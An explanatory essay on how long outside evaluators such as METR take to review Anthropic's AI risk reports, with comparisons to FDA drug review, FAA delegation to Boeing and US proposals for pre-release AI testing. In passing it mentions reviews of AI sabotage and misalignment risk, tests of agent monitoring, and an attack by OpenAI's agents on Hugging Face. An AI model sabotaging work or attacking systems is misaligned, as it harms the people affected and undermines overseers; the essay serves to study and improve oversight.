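METR had not yet sent its draft when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it gave only to selected organisations. METR noted that its findings did not apply to the new model. Readers who wanted an outside opinion on the most capable Claude model therefore got one about its predecessor, a month late. METR's next review of this kind of risk at Anthropic appeared 212 days after the Mythos Preview announcement, on November 5.

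### A survey in place of saturated tests

Anthropic had automated tests of whether a model could do research on its own, but Opus 4.6 had saturated most of them, meaning that it scored near the top. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model can't do a researcher's job, but a high score doesn't show that it can, because a model may pass every test and still fail at the real work. In November 2025, a thread by wunan on the forum LessWrong had already discussed Anthropic's statement that all its tests of AI research were close to saturation. The company had also reported that heavy users of its models estimated their own median speedup at a factor of two, which at least one participant did not believe.

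For Opus 4.6, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. People now did a step that machines had done before. In the 100-day pipeline with fast testing, building and running all the tests takes 1.3 days, so a week-long survey would add far more time than the automated tests it supplemented.

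Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the answer that implied the least risk. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR wrote that an accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one gave no direct answer.

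The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which METR considered a significant flaw. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have picked the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%. If all 16 respondents had believed it was 40%, the results would have looked just as reassuring, even though a 40% chance is not very low. Asking more people would not fix this, and METR rated the small sample as only a minor issue. It recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write any percentage.

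METR also suspected that the survey nudged people towards reassuring answers. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that it would use the survey to rule a higher risk level in or out, and in the table with the crucial question, it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Only people whose answers implied more risk received follow-up messages. METR saw summaries of those conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone.

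Even a neutral survey would have depended on staff knowing how much AI could do. METR doubted that they knew, because its own randomised trials had shown that developers judge AI's effect on their work badly. Such trials would give better evidence than a survey, but they are getting harder to run. METR (2026) reported in a February update that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and that those who ran several agents at once could not reliably record how long each task took. Better AI, which had already weakened the automated tests, was therefore also weakening one of the human methods that might replace them.

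Two other significant objections concerned the argument itself, and even a perfect survey about replacing entry-level researchers would not have resolved them. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for every other field, without explaining why automation could not become dangerous sooner in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. It had also considered only full automation. METR pointed out that progress could still become much faster if AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction.

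### Evidence that took months to arrive

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. Additional information from Anthropic helped, but METR also needed its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the fact that months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

The same thing had happened in March, when METR reviewed a separate Anthropic report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this conclusion because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

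Some of the 92 days were therefore useful, because evidence emerged during them that did not exist on the day of release. A reviewer who could read and write instantly would have finished sooner but without that evidence. METR said that without outside evidence it would probably have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues as critical. If Anthropic had needed METR's approval before the release, the review could easily have taken longer.

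Waiting for such evidence is reasonable only if the danger would first appear in mild forms. Waiting works badly for models that a company uses only internally, because few outsiders would notice a problem. METR had argued in January 2025 that testing before public release is inadequate because models can be dangerous before they are released.

### What AI could have shortened

METR's dates mark when it exchanged documents, so they give only limits on how long each kind of work took.

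| Work | When it happened | Could AI shorten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and analysis | Mostly March 6 to 25 | Yes |
| Questions and answers | Mostly before April 14 | Only by preparing them, since Anthropic had to decide what to share |
| Drafting | Mostly March 25 to April 14 | Yes |
| Comments, revision and a second version | April 14 to 27 | Partly |
| Anthropic's publication check | At most April 27 to May 8 | Partly, but the company had to approve the result |

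If a reviewer needed 20 hours to read the section, the supporting documents and Anthropic's answers, reading took up two and a half of the 45 working days between March 6 and May 8. Instant reading would then have made the review about 6% faster.

A much more generous estimate is to count all the review time before April 14 as reading and drafting that AI could do instantly. This would remove 39 days, leaving the other 24 days of the review and the 29 days before it. The lag would fall from 92 days to 53, a speedup of 1.7. The real gain would be smaller, because METR spent some of those 39 days waiting for answers.

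An AI with access to the raw survey answers could have caught the missing response in seconds, but METR learned of it only through correspondence with Anthropic. No reviewer, human or AI, could use the information until Anthropic decided to share it.

Negotiation also added work. Anthropic planned to correct its report in response to METR's criticisms, so METR wrote one review of the existing report and another of the version it expected. The planned changes made clear that one person had not answered directly and added the word "modest" to the description of the survey question. They resolved two of METR's nine objections and left the central argument unchanged. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. It did neither, so the checking, which took up to 11 days, did not change what was published.

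The 29 days before the official start are harder to explain. METR was busy for much of that time. It received the sabotage report on February 11 and a revised version on March 3, and published its review on March 12 (METR 2026). It also assessed several companies from February 16 to March 16, as described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR may have needed to finish some of this work before taking on more, in which case human throughput contributed to the lag. But Anthropic also had to prepare the evidence it shared on March 6, and it is unclear from the record which was waiting for the other.

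An outside review can take less than 63 days. METR completed the sabotage review in 29 days, even though Anthropic revised the report partway through and METR had to review both versions.

### Two reviews of the August report

Anthropic's August report covered the models the company had on July 15. It was out by August 14, when Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described it. METR reviewed two of the report's sections separately.

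*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), dated October 20, describes itself as relatively lightweight and is based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic again had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication check.

For the section on automated R&D, METR had much more material, including a private version of the report and a large amount of internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on November 5. METR agreed that the July 15 models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

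The extra access mattered because the public and private reports gave different impressions. In public, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

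Anyone with both versions could have found the difference in an afternoon, but the public did not learn of it until at least 83 days after the report came out. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not used its power to request an outside review of this report.

### The November assessment of research acceleration

METR reviewed the R&D section as part of a larger project on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the project from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours of human work. METR held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It used much of the free model access Anthropic provided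 to analyse the data, so AI was already helping with the review.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out a week after the project ended. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3.

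The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic had understated its earlier progress, or its models were less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

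METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computing power as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but stressed how uncertain this was. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Staff can also work much faster without the company's models improving nearly as fast.

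Benchmark saturation had also created human work here. Models were again scoring near the top of the benchmarks, which could not show how far progress extended to messier tasks. In February, Anthropic had dealt with a similar gap by surveying 16 people. By autumn, an outside team was spending eleven weeks conducting interviews and weighing conflicting explanations. That is still a modest amount of labour for a large company or a well-funded evaluator. If METR repeated the project for every risk report, at two to four reports a year, it would need 1 to 2.5 people working full time.

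The deeper access came with much heavier redaction. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. It said the information could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

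METR could say when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, which is better than leaving readers to guess. But anyone who wants to check the central estimate still has to trust METR's judgement. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defended the general approach of letting evaluators see confidential information and publish reasoned conclusions about it. A few weeks earlier, the researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned that companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify. She argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. If a judgement is justified only when the public can examine it, the November publication did not fully end the assurance lag.

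### Whether the lag is shrinking

The table measures each lag from a model's release or, for the August report, from July 15. The models in that report were already in use by then, so their true lags were longer.

| METR review published | Subject | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | 159 for Opus 4, 84 for Opus 4.1 |
| March 12, 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | 35 |
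| May 8, 2026 | Automated R&D with Opus 4.6 | 92 |
| October 20, 2026 | Misalignment of the July 15 models | At least 97 |
| November 5, 2026 | Automated R&D with the July 15 models | At least 113 |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of these reviews. The lag fell sharply after it but has since risen again. The reviews differ too much in subject and depth to establish a trend, but there is no sign in the dates that the lag is now shrinking.

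If models improve 1.9 times as fast as they did, a 92-day lag covers as much progress as 175 days used to. METR would have to finish its review in about 48 days to be no further behind than before.

Human reading time explains little of the delay. The public August report has 186 pages, which take just over nine hours to read at three minutes a page. The lightweight October review appeared at least 67 days after the report, and the November review, which drew on a project with 1,100 hours of work, appeared at least 83 days after it. If the time needed for reading and analysis had determined these delays, they should have differed much more.

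A shortage of available reviewers is a better explanation, because even a short review can wait a long time for somebody to start it. Between August and October, METR also evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, testified to the US Senate and published the results of an earlier three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. But METR had access to Opus 5.5 before its release, so it could publish a summary of its evaluation on September 22, the date on the model's system card. Such an evaluation is narrower than a review of a whole safety argument, but it shows that an outside assessment doesn't have to come months late.

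Both possible bottlenecks are now easing. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough to pay for 142 person-years of work at an assumed $500,000 each, though qualified people may be harder to find than money. In October, Anthropic said it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so reviewers may no longer need to wait for a package of documents. If the next review comes out sooner, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible unless METR publishes when it asked each question and when Anthropic answered.

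## Drug and aircraft regulators: hire reviewers, delegate or wait

With more money and better access, METR may soon be able to review AI models faster. US regulators of drugs and aircraft faced similar shortages of qualified reviewers decades ago. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hired more of them, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking. Several current proposals for AI would instead make companies wait.

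### More reviewers at the drug agency

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA its trial results, and the agency's staff decide whether the drug is safe and effective. In the early 1990s the review typically took more than two years. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies began paying fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers. In return, the agency promised to clear its backlog and meet deadlines. By 1997 it aimed to review 90% of standard applications within 12 months.

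The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2002 that the FDA's drug review staff had grown by 77% in the first eight years, from about 1,300 full-time equivalents to about 2,300. Meanwhile, the median approval time for standard drugs fell from 27 months to 14, a speedup of 1.93.

Human throughput at the FDA was not fixed. In theory, adding a second team removes a queue without shortening any single review, so the large drop in approval time suggests that applications had spent much of the 27 months waiting. The new deadlines may also have helped. But in a 2003 study, *Approval Times for New Drugs*, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that the number of staff was what mattered, whether fees or taxes paid for them.

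The gains then levelled off. The FDA cut its goal for standard applications to 10 months by 2002 and has not shortened it since, although its staff kept growing. Extra staff would be expected to help less once the queue was gone, though companies may also have cared more about predictable dates than about faster reviews.

Review is only the last part of a drug's development. If the human trials take six years, cutting approval from 27 months to 14 reduces the total time for trials and review from 99 months to 86, a speedup of only 1.15 times. More reviewers can't make patients respond to a treatment sooner. Most AI tests finish in days, so review is a larger share of the total time and hiring reviewers should shorten the process more.

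### Whether faster reviews were less safe

According to the General Accounting Office, 3.10% of the new drugs the FDA approved from 1985 to 1992 were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.47% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. The agency approved only a few hundred new drugs in each period, so the difference is about one drug.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and colleagues found that drug approvals piled up just before the FDA's review deadlines. Those drugs later had more withdrawals and severe safety warnings than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff had disputed the data in an earlier version of this research. If the finding is right, the harm came from rushing the end of the review, not from having more reviewers.

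Faster approval also helped patients. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008) that earlier access to drugs saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. A similar calculation for AI would be much harder, because the worst outcomes have never happened and could outweigh all the benefits of an earlier release.

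The FDA has also tried to speed up its reviewers with AI. In May 2025, after a pilot, one of its scientists said tasks that used to take three days now took minutes. The following month the agency gave all its staff Elsa, a language model that summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and writes code. By December the agency said that more than 70% of staff had used Elsa, and it had added AI agents for longer tasks, including parts of reviews.

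A ten-month review contains about 210 working days. If ten three-day tasks lay on its critical path, doing them all instantly would make the review 1.17 times as fast. The real gain could be smaller, because reviewers need time to check for invented studies, which staff told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa sometimes produced. The FDA has not shown how much of any change in review times is due to AI.

Reorganising the human work promised far more. In June 2025, the FDA announced a voucher programme that aimed to cut the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two. Companies submit part of the application early, and specialists from different offices assess the drug together in a one-day meeting. If the agency can do this safely, most of the time in a normal review isn't needed for reading the application. But the programme covers only a few drugs, which may get faster reviews only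 because they move ahead of others in the queue.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The FAA has to confirm that every new aircraft design meets its safety rules. Since 2009, it has allowed a unit inside Boeing to make many of these compliance findings on its behalf. The FAA approves the unit's procedures, decides which findings to keep for itself and supervises the rest. The FAA had previously appointed the individual engineers, but Boeing chose the unit's members, who reported to Boeing managers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw the unit's roughly 1,500 employees.

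In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that without delegation the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year to do all the certification work.

A certification plan sets out how a manufacturer will show that part of an aircraft meets the rules. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the 87 plans for the Boeing 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

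One 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor activated MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Several official inquiries examined how the FAA came to approve it.

The inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing system, so the FAA gave it little attention. Boeing later raised the limit on how far MCAS could move part of the tail, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not.

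A House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that at least four of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA had known that a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected activation of MCAS in a simulator. Boeing had classed the outcome as catastrophic, but none of the four told the FAA. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

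More FAA staff would have solved only part of the problem. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA's oversight office had too few specialists. But the House committee described cases, including one on the 737 MAX, in which FAA specialists had done the work and their managers overruled them in Boeing's favour.

The crashes also had many causes besides delegation. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors in the first crash, including a badly calibrated replacement sensor, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react and information missing from the pilots' manuals. In January 2020, a committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended delegation as an effective part of a safe system.

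The FAA can take back delegated work when it has to. By August 2020, its staff had spent more than 60,000 hours (about 30 person-years) reviewing the changes to the grounded 737 MAX. The aircraft returned to service after 20 months on the ground. Since September 2025, the FAA and Boeing have issued the final safety certificates for some newly built aircraft in alternating weeks, which gives the agency a regular sample to compare with Boeing's work.

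Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people who act for it, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information. The agency must also check the assumptions behind a new safety-critical feature before delegating findings about it. A company that lets an AI system approve minor updates would need a similar rule. Skipping human review of minor changes saves the most time, but a dangerous change can look minor, as MCAS did.

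### Government review before an AI release

Officials in the Trump administration had compared their plans for AI oversight to an "FDA for AI", but the president's June 2026 executive order rules out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press explains. The order creates a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. An unsigned draft from May allowed 90 days. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR Group (2026).

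Companies may have less choice than the word "voluntary" implies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order made approval compulsory in practice. The government had withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Claude Fable, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies at the government's request. Lawfare reported in October that Anthropic's models were unavailable from June 12 to July 1, a wait of 19 days. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of such a wait is spent on testing.

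Two proposals in Congress would put approval or delay into law. Both would give powers to the Commerce Department, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI already tests models before release under voluntary agreements that cover risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The table shows the proposals' status in early December 2026.

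| Proposal | What a company would wait for | Who would test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Up to 30 days of government access | Government | In force, voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Independent organisations | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 |
| SAFE AI Act | Tests before internal or external use; possible limits on capability growth | Government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |

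The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), CAISI could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or the resources they put into development. It could also require a specified level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. One of the draft's three sponsors is a Republican. When the sponsors released an outline in November, Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

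Emergency powers to halt a model would start almost immediately, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. A company that released a model every three weeks, as Anthropic did in September, would release 26 models in that time.

A fixed waiting period gives reviewers a guaranteed amount of time, but it can end before they finish. METR's review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 took 29 days, so it would just have fitted within the 30-day window. Its review of the automated research section took 63 days, which would have overrun that window but fitted within the 90 days of the May draft. Under a rule like the MONITOR Act's, the company must wait for a decision, so any shortage of evaluators would delay the release.

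### How many evaluators AI would need

The most detailed evidence on the labour involved comes from METR's November assessment, which took about 1,100 hours. Finishing that work in 30 days would take six or seven full-time people, assuming they could divide it well. If six companies each needed three such assessments a year for each of ten kinds of risk, the work would take about 200,000 hours a year, or 100 people working full time. The FDA added about ten times that many people in eight years, and the UK's AI Security Institute alone said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff.

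The calculation leaves out training, management and the time spent waiting for companies to answer. It also assumes people qualified to judge a biological threat are as easy to find as people who can analyse benchmark data. Money is unlikely to be the obstacle. The FDA now charges about $4.7 million to review a new drug application that includes clinical data. At the $500,000 per person-year assumed for METR, that fee would pay for about 17 projects the size of METR's November assessment.

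The companies may soon pay for more reviewers, though not through a regulator. Six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House on September 29 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by January 31, 2027 to review compliance, but no date is set for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

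Drug companies pay fees too, but they can't choose their reviewer or stop paying one that rejects a drug. An AI company that hires its own auditor can pick a lenient one. The accord could therefore add reviewers without making their judgements more independent, and a lack of independence was also the weakness of Boeing's unit.

### Slowing development to the speed of assurance

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. New models would then arrive no faster than people could assess them.

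Amodei gives two reasons for writing the September essay. AI had begun to speed up its own development considerably that summer, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face showed what a badly aligned group of more capable agents might do. He thinks slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them. He believes an extra year or two now, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

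His plan begins with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's, a measure Anthropic has adopted on its own. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a sequel published in November, adds principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

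More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse but asks why the industry should regulate itself. Karpf also points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow.

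The main objection is that competitors, especially in China, would not slow down. According to PBS, President Trump gave this reason for refusing to sign the May draft, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that even the limits imposed in June could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Amodei partly shares this concern and rejects a complete pause, in part because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

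In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms, so they would have less to copy if American companies had less capable models.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this reply. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they catch up after 12 months. American companies will have made six months' worth of progress in that time, so slowing down gains them six months for safety work. If Chinese companies also slow, to three quarters speed, they take 24 months to catch up and the gain is a full year, which is the low end of the year or two that Amodei wants. A longer pause on these terms would need a larger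 lead or an international agreement.

Hiring evaluators makes sense first because it doesn't use up any of the lead. Slowing down is better suited to work that more people can't speed up, such as waiting to see whether mild forms of a danger appear in use, or developing a test for a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure.

### How long an approval lasts

The comparison with drugs and aircraft fails most clearly after approval. A drug keeps the same active ingredient for as long as a company sells it. If the company sells it for 20 years, a ten-month review is about 4% as long as that period. Anthropic announced a more capable model 61 days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, so METR would have had to finish its review in two and a half days to match that 4%.

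A developer can change a model's instructions, safeguards and tools while the model is on sale. A drug company often needs the FDA's permission to change its manufacturing process, and an aircraft manufacturer needs approval to change a design.

An unapproved drug in a warehouse also does little harm, while an unreleased AI model can be dangerous inside the company. To address this, the draft SAFE AI Act also requires tests before internal use.

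Reviewers could save time by examining only what has changed since the previous AI model. The FAA did this with the 737 MAX, which it certified as a new version of a design from the 1960s. As with updates to a safety case, this works only if people can tell which changes matter, and that is harder for a newly trained model than for an aircraft.

The FDA already approves some updates to AI medical devices in advance, under a system that Congress approved in 2022. The manufacturer describes the planned updates, explains how it will test them and sets limits on their effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those updates without a new application. A frontier developer could use the same approach for small updates to a model's safeguards, but not for a successor model whose abilities nobody can describe in advance.
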